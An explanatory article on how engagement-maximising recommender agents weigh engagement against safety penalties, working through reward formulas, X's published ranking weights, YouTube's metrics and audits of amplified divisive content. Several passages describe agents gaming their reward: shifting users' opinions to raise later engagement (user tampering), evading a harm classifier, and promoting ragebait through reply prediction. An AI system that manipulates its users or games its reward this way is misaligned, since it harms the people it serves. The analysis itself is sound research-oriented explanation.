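# Engagement-maximising agents and safety penalties: how reward functions trade engagement against harm

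## Engagement, harm and the reward function

An engagement-maximising agent is a software system that chooses what to show or say to people to increase their use of a product. The most familiar examples are recommender systems, which select and order the posts, videos, songs or goods on an online platform, and companion chatbots are a newer example. Engagement means measured use, such as minutes spent, clicks, replies, messages sent or return visits. Some of what holds people's attention also hurts them, so developers often subtract a penalty from the agent's score when it shows harmful material or when users ask for less of it. Whether the penalty protects anyone depends on the rest of the scoring formula and on how the agent uses that formula.

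A video feed, which plays a clip, records what the viewer does and plays another, is an agent. So is a companion chatbot, which people talk to for company. At every step, the agent faces a situation (the viewer's history and the time of day, or the conversation so far) and takes an action (a clip, or a reply). Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. The feed's policy may be a predictive model followed by a sort, while the chatbot's is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. The reward function is the formula that gives each outcome a number, and training or tuning adjusts the policy to raise that number. Engineers write the reward function, but nobody writes the policy line by line, so it can include behaviour that scores well but that nobody intended.

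### The basic formula

A simple reward function with safety penalties looks like this:

**R = m − λh − μo**

| Symbol | What it measures | Unit | In the video feed | In the companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | use of the product | minutes | time spent watching | time spent talking |
| h | harmful exposures | a count | clips that promote self-harm | replies that encourage self-harm |
| o | opt-outs | a count | presses of "not interested" | a deleted account |
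| λ (lambda) | penalty weight for harm | minutes per harmful exposure | | |
| μ (mu) | penalty weight for opt-outs | minutes per opt-out | | |

R is measured in minutes, so λ must be in minutes per harmful exposure. If λ is 10, one harmful exposure cancels ten minutes of use.

Suppose the feed could give a viewer either a 50-minute evening with two harmful clips or a 35-minute evening with none. At λ = 10, the long evening scores 50 − 20 = 30, so the agent does better with the short one, which scores 35. At λ = 5, the long evening scores 40, so the agent does better with that. The two evenings score the same when λ is 7.5 minutes per exposure, which is the 15 extra minutes divided by the two clips. Below that value, the penalty still lowers R, but the agent shows the viewer the harmful clips anyway.

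λ is therefore a price, and an agent that earns enough minutes can pay it. (A constraint, by contrast, caps h outright, though a mathematical device, the Lagrange multiplier, links caps to prices.) Only relative size matters. Doubling every term in the formula changes no decision, which is why m can go without a weight of its own.

Published systems use variants of this penalty. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that maximises the probability of a click minus λ times the probability that the user ends up choosing something harmful. Here λ is measured in clicks per harmful choice, but it still sets the weight on harm relative to engagement. *First, do no harm* (2026) describes RankAid, a method for people at risk of suicide. It starts from an item's relevance and subtracts a weight times the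 item's risk times the user's vulnerability, which runs from 0 for a stable person to 1 for someone in extreme crisis. It also adds a bonus for content that might calm the user. The penalty for harm therefore rises with the user's vulnerability and is zero for most of the population. This is sensible in principle, but it depends heavily on the vulnerability estimate, which RankAid takes as an input from some outside method.

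A negative term in a company's reward function may penalise something other than harm, so readers need to check what it counts. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, penalises "shallow closeups", in which a user opens an image and leaves it almost at once without doing anything else. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write this penalty as −λ times the number of such events, the same form as the harm term above. Its purpose is to keep people coming back, and in a month-long test a tuned version raised total time spent by 0.35%. Reports and hides also fell, so users may well have been better off.

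The harm count h is also difficult to obtain. In practice it comes from a harm signal, such as a classifier's score or a user's report. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) describes penalty terms as a current practice in research on safe agents, and notes that they require the agent to estimate which actions might be harmful, which can be hard to do in advance.

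### Ranking, learning over time, and testing

Products can use the same formula in quite different ways, and feeds usually use it to score items. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical pipeline. The platform removes items that break its rules, picks plausible candidates from a pool that can run to billions, gives each one a numerical score for this user at this moment, and then adjusts the order for secondary goals such as variety. The penalty normally belongs in the scoring step.

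The ranker scores clips before they are watched, so it has to use predictions of m, h and o. Suppose λ is 10 and μ is 60. One clip has a predicted watch time of 4 minutes, a 5% chance of being harmful and a 1% chance of prompting a "not interested" response, so its score is 4 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 2.9. Another has a predicted watch time of 3.2 minutes, a 0.5% chance of being harmful and a 0.2% chance of prompting "not interested", so its score is 3.2 − 0.05 − 0.12 = 3.03. The second clip ranks higher despite its shorter predicted watch time. Real platforms combine many more predictions, but they also compute a score for each item and sort by it.

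A plain ranker of this kind looks at one showing at a time. Reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, can look further. Here the target is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole sequence of steps:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

R₀ is the reward from the present step, R₁ from the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a minute of use ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a minute now. At γ = 0, the agent is myopic, meaning it maximises only R₀.

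The discount factor γ can change which clip an agent chooses. Suppose a sensational clip yields 5 minutes of viewing now but leaves the viewer jaded, so that each later step yields 1 minute, while a better clip yields 3 minutes now and 2 at each later step. A myopic agent plays the sensational clip. At γ = 0.9, the later steps add 9 discounted minutes to the sensational clip and 18 to the better one, for totals of 14 and 21, so the agent plays the better clip. A longer horizon serves the viewer's interest in this example, but it does not always do so. If the sensational clip left the viewer hooked and watching more at later steps, giving those steps more weight would favour that clip even more.

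Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, give a reward function for a music feed. Each track earns 1 if the listener likes it, plus a tenth of the fraction played, and the agent maximises the discounted sum over a session with γ = 0.9. One like adds as much reward as ten tracks played to the end. The function has no penalty term. This sequential model describes a companion chatbot at least as well as a music feed, since each reply affects what the user writes next and whether the user returns the next day.

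People also apply the formula themselves, without an algorithm, when they choose between versions of a product. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the existing version or a changed one and compares the average behaviour of the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups is very probably the effect of the change. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on such experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu advise companies to settle on one "overall evaluation criterion", which may be a weighted combination of several goals. Microsoft runs over 10,000 experiments a year on its search engine Bing, and weighs revenue against measures of user experience such as sessions per user.

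A weighted criterion of this sort is a reward function, and the product team acts as the optimiser. Suppose a new version of the feed raises average use from 42 to 43 minutes a day and harmful exposures from 0.10 to 0.15 per user. Each extra exposure comes with 20 extra minutes of use, so a team that launches the change has, at least implicitly, accepted a λ below 20.

Averages can also hide losses among some users. When Pinterest first tested its penalty on shallow closeups, the overall figures for its home feed improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention falling among less active users. Wang and colleagues traced this to the cut-off, which counted any closeup abandoned in under one second as shallow. Halving the cut-off for those users eliminated the losses.

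### What most deployed feeds are

Most of the evidence suggests that feeds are simpler than the systems often pictured in public discussion, which plan weeks ahead. Chee and colleagues call "top-k" recommendation, which shows the k highest-scoring items, the algorithm of choice for many production systems. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, judge reinforcement learning methods for recommendation to be largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Some deployed systems do use reinforcement learning, but not always to optimise long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues point to two, OneRec and OxygenREC, that instead use it to bring the recommender into line with an existing ranking model. Wang and colleagues cite practical obstacles to using reinforcement learning: the amount of interaction data required, the enormous number of possible actions,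 and reward designs that do not carry over from one part of a product to another.

Some failures need a long horizon. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe an agent that shifts a user's opinions because the changed user will engage more later. A one-step ranker gets no credit in training for that later engagement, so training does not directly push it toward this strategy, though its recommendations may still change people as a side effect. However, a penalty that is too small, or a classifier that misses the harm, can cause a one-step ranker to fail just as easily as a long-horizon learner.

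The distinction between rankers and agents that plan is not sharp, however. Pinterest's ranker does not plan, but some of its training labels are discounted sums of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow later in the session, so its predictions partly reflect later behaviour. Repeatedly selecting the best-performing system can have a similar effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examined learners that behave as if they had no incentive to change their users, and found that the incentive can surface when an outer procedure repeatedly keeps the best performers. A company that keeps whichever ranker wins its A/B tests is also selecting in this way. The experiments did not involve real product teams, so this is an analogy, but it is a reason to consider whether a system could learn to change its users even if it is only a ranker.

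### Why companies measure engagement

Engagement data costs almost nothing to collect because the service already records clicks and viewing time, and the numbers are ready within seconds. Income also tends to rise with engagement. Moehring and colleagues explain that a platform funded by advertising earns more when people spend more time on it, and that the extra activity yields data that improves ad targeting. A subscription service needs its members to stay, so its formula is somewhat different. *GenRec* (2026) reports that Netflix, when training its ranker, gives more weight to the kinds of viewing that tend to come before a member returns or explores more of the catalogue.

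Executives mostly care about retention, meaning whether people are still using the product months later. In *Ranking by engagement* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham argues that platforms would give up a good deal of engagement for retention, and that teams are given short-term engagement targets mainly because those are easier to measure. Retention is a poor training signal because it arrives late, it is sparse, and nobody can tell which of a thousand recommendations brought a person back. In Pinterest's data, only about 4% of barely active users went on to be active at least three days a week for two weeks.

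Engagement therefore serves as a measurable proxy for the quantity that matters. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray argues that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. That seems right in general, though compulsive use would look much the same in the logs. The proxy is weakest over short periods, since one very long night with a companion chatbot could mean delight, loneliness or a crisis.

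An engagement measure used as a reward is subject to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that when a bug in a Bing test gave users very poor search results, queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again because the first attempt had failed, and clicked on advertisements because the ordinary results were worse. An agent rewarded for either figure would have learned to make the search results worse. Bing's experimenters made sessions per user their key measure instead, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. The harm count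 h is also a proxy, and an agent can lower it by showing less harm or by showing harm that the classifier does not recognise.

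## How a feed turns predicted behaviour into one score

X, formerly Twitter, has published the formula that ranks posts in "For You", its default feed. It released the code on 20 January 2026, ten days after Elon Musk, who controls the company, promised to do so and to publish updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The public code lacked the numeric weights until August, when X released a version 10 to 15 times larger, as TechCrunch reported in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Anyone can now use the weights to calculate how a penalty in a deployed feed changes a post's score.

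### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

When someone opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the code's documentation, describes two main sources. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches the rest of X by turning the user's history into a list of numbers, doing the same for every post, and retrieving the posts whose numbers best match the user's. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts.

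A first set of filters removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. An existing block is therefore a constraint that no amount of predicted engagement can override. The blocking penalty in the formula below applies to blocks the user has not made yet.

The ranking model then estimates what this user would do with each remaining post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and xAI adapted it from its own Grok-1. It takes in the user's past likes, replies and shares, and outputs a probability for each possible action, from liking the post to reporting it. xAI lists fifteen such actions, and JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August version. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates.

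A separate step combines the predictions into one number:

**S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …**

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, w₁ is its weight, and so on. For a few quantities, such as viewing time, the software predicts an amount instead of a probability. After some adjustments, it picks the 50 highest-scoring posts and checks whether each may appear. The feed shows 35, and the 15 spares replace any that fail the check.

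xAI says it has removed every hand-written feature and most hand-written rules from the system. The weights are therefore one of the few places where X's staff still state directly what the feed should reward.

### The weights

*X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the values in the August code. Social Media Today gives the same main figures but rounds the negative ones.

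| Predicted behaviour | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Dwell (time spent looking at the post) | 0.004 per second |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

This is R = m − λh − μo with more terms, and with points in place of minutes. The positive rows add up to m. A report is the harm signal, so λ is 234 points per report. Blocks, mutes and presses of "not interested" are opt-outs, each with its own μ. Because every row is in points, any row can be converted into any other. For example, a report that was certain to happen would subtract as many points as 58,500 seconds of dwell, or a little over 16 hours, would add.

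X's engineers explain in a comment above the weights that the numbers reflect both how much the company values an action and how often people take it, so the table doesn't show only how much X values each action. Copying a link is rare, so its probability is always small, and it needs a large weight to affect the total. Differences in frequency may also explain why blocking someone has a smaller penalty than pressing "not interested", even though blocking is more drastic.

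### A worked example

Suppose the model makes these predictions for one user and one post. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are X's.

| Behaviour | Prediction | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.05 | 0.5 | +0.025 |
| Reply | 0.02 | 5 | +0.100 |
| Dwell | 20 seconds | 0.004 | +0.080 |
| Report | 0.0005 | −234 | −0.117 |
| "Not interested" | 0.002 | −43.2 | −0.0864 |
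| **Score** | | | **+0.0016** |

The gains come to 0.205 and the penalties to 0.2034, which leaves a score of 0.0016. If the author rewrites the post to be more provocative and the reply probability doubles to 0.04, the score rises to 0.1016, more than sixty times what it was, even though the user is as likely as before to report the post or ask for less of the same.

The rewrite could make the post more objectionable without lowering its rank. Doubling the replies adds 0.1 points, whether the replies are angry or friendly, and this offsets an 85% increase in the probability of a report, from 0.0005 to about 0.0009.

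X appears to have run into this problem. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote on 18 August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make readers angry enough to respond. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes the post. To address the problem, X began favouring replies between friends in July. If the user and the author follow each other and the post is original, the code adds 15 to the reply weight, raising it from 5 to 20. This is a fourfold increase, although Bier described it as a "15x boost".

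With the same predictions as above, a post from a mutual follow would score 0.3016. The stranger's provocative version still scores 0.1016, because X did not lower the ordinary reply weight, but it now ranks behind more posts from mutual follows. Bier said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, while Engadget's reporter doubted this, based on their own feed. Neither remark is enough to judge how well the change worked.

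### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular user will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. A stranger's report therefore does not subtract 234 points from the post's score. Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes.

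Reports are also much rarer than likes. In the worked example, the user is 100 times as likely to like the post as to report it, so the report term is 4.68 times the size of the like term, not 468 times. The penalty is still heavy, because even a certain like would add only 0.5 points to a post's score, and a report probability of about 0.2% would cancel that.

A group of people therefore cannot push a post down the feed through this formula simply by reporting it many times. JOPR adds that a coordinated campaign might still work by other routes, such as moderation or the data X uses to train the model.

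The penalty also protects people unevenly, because it depends on how likely each user is to report a post. A cruel post drops in the feeds of users likely to report it but can stay near the top for those who would enjoy it. This is a sensible way to spare people what they dislike, but it does much less to protect someone who is harmed by a post and has no wish to report it.

### Totals below zero

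If the penalties outweigh the gains, the sum is negative, and X handles such posts separately. Mintlify hosts documentation that reproduces the relevant function from an earlier 2026 version of the code. In simplified notation:

- if S is zero or more, the new score is S + ε
- if S is below zero, the new score is ε × (S + N) / W

ε (epsilon) is a small constant, N is the combined size of the negative weights, and W is a larger total taken over all the weights. S can never fall below −N, because no probability exceeds 1, so S + N is never negative. Dividing by W then gives a fraction between 0 and 1, and the new score lands somewhere between 0 and ε. Every post whose gains at least match its penalties gets ε or more. The posts with negative totals therefore end up in a narrow band underneath all the others, still in their original order: a post at −0.05 stays above one at −10. JOPR finds the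 same behaviour in the August code.

The post in the worked example has a total of 0.0016, just above zero. If its report probability rose from 0.0005 to 0.00051, its total would fall to about −0.0007 and it would rank behind every candidate with a total of zero or more. With thousands of candidates for 50 places, that will usually keep it out of the feed. The post could still appear if the feed ran short of better candidates, and a slightly higher reply probability would bring its total back above zero.

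The band also prevents discounts from raising negative scores. Later steps demote posts by multiplying their scores by discounts such as 0.75, which would raise a score of −0.20 to −0.15.

### Adjustments after the sum

Several of those later steps add variety. If one author has several posts in the pool, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. One post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Another step weighs a post's score against its similarity to other posts, so that the feed does not fill with near-copies. Finally, the advertising software may move ordinary posts so that advertisements sit next to content it classes as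 safe for brands.

The percentage discounts reduce a post's gains and penalties by the same proportion. They can change which post ranks first, but they don't change how many replies it takes to offset a report.

### Twitter's 2023 weights

Twitter published its ranking code in the spring of 2023, and *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) reproduces the weights from April of that year, which preceded those in X's August table. A like counted 0.5 and a repost 1, as they do now. A reply counted 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75, or 150 times as much as a like. A report counted −369, and a combined category for blocks, mutes and requests to see less counted −74.

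Both versions favour conversation, but the 2023 version did so more strongly. A reply was worth 27 likes then and is worth 10 now. A report cancelled out 27 replies then and cancels out 47 now, so the penalty's weight has risen by about 70% relative to replies, the behaviour most likely to offset it. The effect on real feeds is harder to judge because X has replaced the model that makes the predictions. If the new model gives lower report probabilities for the same posts, some or all of that increase disappears.

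Published weights also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already changed the weights file once since releasing it. The article also presented the heavy weight on negative feedback as a benefit, since users could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they did not want.

The code that X published in 2025 was less informative than the earlier release. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 30 ranking weights in it, all set to 0.0. The real values were in a configuration system outside the public code, so readers could see which kinds of engagement X predicted but not which ones it rewarded.

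### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveys

A platform can also change what it predicts, as YouTube has done twice. Its early recommender favoured videos that people were likely to click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, reasoning that people abandon a video that does not match its title. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that the change caused an immediate 20% drop in views, but YouTube kept it.

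Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, explain how the ranker came to predict watch time. They trained a model to tell showings that led to a click from showings that did not, but they weighted each click by how long the person went on to watch. The odds that such a model learns are approximately:

**odds = total minutes watched / number of showings without a click**

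Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for a total of 100 minutes. The odds are 100 minutes divided by the 980 showings without a click, or about 0.102, which is close to the average of 0.1 minutes per showing. A video with a deceptive thumbnail might get 60 clicks from 1,000 showings, but if each viewer leaves after half a minute, its odds are 30/940, or about 0.032. The deceptive video would rank first by clicks but well behind the other by watch time.

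People sometimes spend an hour watching something and regret it, so YouTube began asking a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Goodrow wrote that YouTube counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trains another model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

The survey score supplements engagement. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings, then combines the predictions using weights that engineers tune by hand. Survey answers are a closer measure of what matters than clicks are, though the ranker mostly uses predicted answers. YouTube has not published the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much watch time a predicted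 bad rating offsets.

### What the published weights leave out

X has published its weights, but each penalty also depends on the probability that the trained model predicts. Suppose users like the one in the worked example report such posts one time in 1,000, but the model predicts one time in 2,000. The penalty is then half what it should be, as if X had set the weight at −117. Nobody outside the company can check the live feed for such errors. xAI has released a miniature version of the model that people can run, but *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists the live model's trained parameters among the omissions.

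A preference can also move from the visible formula into the predictor. In the 2023 code, Bekavac and Mayer found explicit multipliers for authors with X's blue checkmark, which people can buy with a subscription. The multipliers quadrupled a post's score for the author's followers and doubled it for everyone else. In the 2025 release those multipliers no longer ran, but the checkmark was still an input to the ranking model. Readers of the code could not tell whether it raised a post's score, lowered it or had little effect.

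In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), an expert at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI) made a similar argument about politics. The expert suggested that Musk does not need programmers to write a political slant into the code, because a model trained on attention will learn that anger keeps people on the platform. A slant could plausibly arise this way without appearing in any weight, but reading the code cannot show that it did.

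Visibility rules, which are separate from the weights, decide whether a post may appear at all. They can allow a post, put it behind a warning, or remove it even if it has a high score. According to JOPR, a post from a stranger faces 26 checks that a post from a followed account does not. X tunes some of its spam detection to catch as much spam as possible, so it also catches innocent posts. Those mistakes matter less when the user doesn't follow the author. Much of this system is public, but X has withheld the instructions for the AI classifiers that label posts, and *What's missing* reports that several severity cut-offs appear in the code as the placeholder 9.99.

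Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it has published, a limit that Bekavac and Mayer note for software releases in general. As a partial check, X lets people who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file that shows whether X has attached any labels to their account or posts. The file may help an author who suspects that X is holding their posts back, but it will not tell a reader why a particular post reached the top of the feed.

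## What an engagement score selects for

X's formula treats angry and friendly replies alike, as signs that the user wants more of the same. Every engagement term relies on a similar assumption. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The two often agree, but when they differ, an agent rewarded for engagement follows revealed preferences. A feed can therefore drift from what its users say they want even before a safety penalty is subtracted from the reward.

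### Why a longer session can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want a refill, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

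The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self may carry on to the next one automatically. Only when it doesn't can the reflective self decide whether to leave. Four quantities determine what happens:

- p, the "moreishness" of the content, is the probability that an item sets off the impulsive self.
- q, its "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
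- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no value and still cost W each. Expected engagement T, in items, and the expected net value S of a visit are therefore:

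**T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

If S would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so that the user wants ten items per visit. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

| p | Items wanted | Unwanted items | Engagement (T) | Value to the user (S) |
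|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The first two increases would look like successes in an A/B test. Engagement peaks at 15 items, when p is about 0.83 and S is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the most engaging feed always leaves the user no better off than staying away. Beyond that point the user quits "cold turkey". A penalty on closed accounts would subtract nothing until the user quits, because the user in this model gives no earlier warning.

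Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If p stays at 0 and the platform finds content with a longer span, so that the user wants 14 items, S rises from 5 to 7. The platform records the same average of 14 items at p = 0.8, but the user gets only one-seventh of the value.

The most engaging content can fall short of the most valuable either because it is moreish or because it holds the user's interest for longer but gives less value per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. With p at 0, twenty items worth 1.2 each yield a net value of 4, while ten items worth 1.5 each yield 5.

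Kleinberg and colleagues also show when engagement works well as a proxy. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. Whether engagement is a good proxy on a given platform therefore depends on the platform's content, which can't be learned from the model. The model also treats the reflective self's view as the user's real preference, which defenders of engagement ranking can reasonably dispute.

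### What Twitter's ranking amplified

The most direct measurement comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

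The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed. The ranking chose tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 each. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. These are averages over ten tweets, so the feed was noticeably angrier, but far from all of its tweets were angry.

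Participants also rated whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter. Overall, they rated the ranking's choices very slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so the ranking was succeeding by the company's measure.

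The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and the audit captured only the top of each feed. Participants might also have misjudged how angry an author was. When Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets instead, the results were similar.

### Values in the feed and values of the user

An angry tweet may still express something the reader cares about. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, therefore compared feeds with their readers' values. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American users of X on the 19 basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale, such as caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected each person's Following and For You feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

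Rank correlation runs from 1, when two lists are in the same order, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. A user's own values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values common in posts from accounts the user followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking amplified from among those posts. Users had chosen accounts that broadly reflected their values, and the ranking tended to pick out the posts that reflected them less.

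The ranking favoured posts expressing conformity to rules, security and tradition, and it demoted posts expressing care and dependability. The mismatch was larger for Democrats. To look for a cause, Epstein and colleagues examined what participants did in the following 24 hours:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
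| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what matched their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, yet X's ranking gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop: Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the ranking learns to predict those replies and shows Democrats more such posts. This fits Nikita Bier's remark about the reply predictor and ragebait.

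The researchers acknowledge that the loop is still a hypothesis. Their labelled sample contained 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, so the figures for replies are probably based on a few dozen. The wider result is better supported, at least for Democrats. In a replication, the correlation between users' values and amplified values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article about the study, makes the stronger claim that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. The figures for likes and reposts show the opposite. A formula that gave those actions more weight relative to replies might therefore produce a feed closer to users' values while still rewarding engagement, though the study did not test one.

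### Separating the ranking from the accounts people follow

A feed may be full of anger because the user follows angry people, not because the algorithm favours anger. Milli and colleagues point out that researchers have wrongly blamed an algorithm before. Many suspected YouTube's recommender of leading viewers to extreme channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

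Epstein and colleagues' measure of amplification deals with this problem best. It covers only posts from accounts the user already follows, so any difference between the posts the ranking promotes and those it leaves behind must come from the selection. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also compared followed accounts with one another, but its result looks rather different. For 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified tweets from far-left accounts they followed by about 22% (margin of error 5% to 43%). Both findings can be true, because Epstein and colleagues measured the values in a post and the audit measured the politics of an account. A ranking could favour accounts that share a user's politics and still choose the posts from those accounts whose values are least like the user's.

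The Milli audit only partly separates the two causes. Its chronological baseline accounts for whom people follow, but Twitter's ranked feed could also include tweets from accounts they didn't follow, so the differences reflect both the ranking and these added tweets. Participants rated the political tweets chosen by the ranking lower than those in the chronological baseline, which rules out the innocent explanation that they wanted the angrier political tweets but had no way to ask for them.

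The same mixture affects the results of *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, each controlled by an AI agent playing one of 14 personas drawn from census and political survey data. Across more than 200,000 showings of posts, the For You feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the Following feed. It amplified right-leaning posts even for left-leaning personas and suppressed left-leaning posts for right-leaning ones. Because the agents had fixed personas, the results can't reflect people with different tastes choosing different feeds, but the strangers' posts in For You may account for some of the gap.

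*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Twitter staff and academics randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed, so these users and those with a ranked feed should have followed similar accounts at the start. They found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

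The ranking also changes whom people follow. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received X's ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Past rankings therefore partly shape what a Following feed shows, and a study that uses that feed as a neutral baseline may understate the ranking's effect.

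### How much weight to give to what people say

Stated preferences can also be unreliable. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because people's answers often fail to predict what they do and may reflect what they think a researcher wants to hear. For example, many people would rather say they want careful reporting than say they want gossip.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce that pressure in a study of young American adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but engaged with them no more than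 with low-quality ones.

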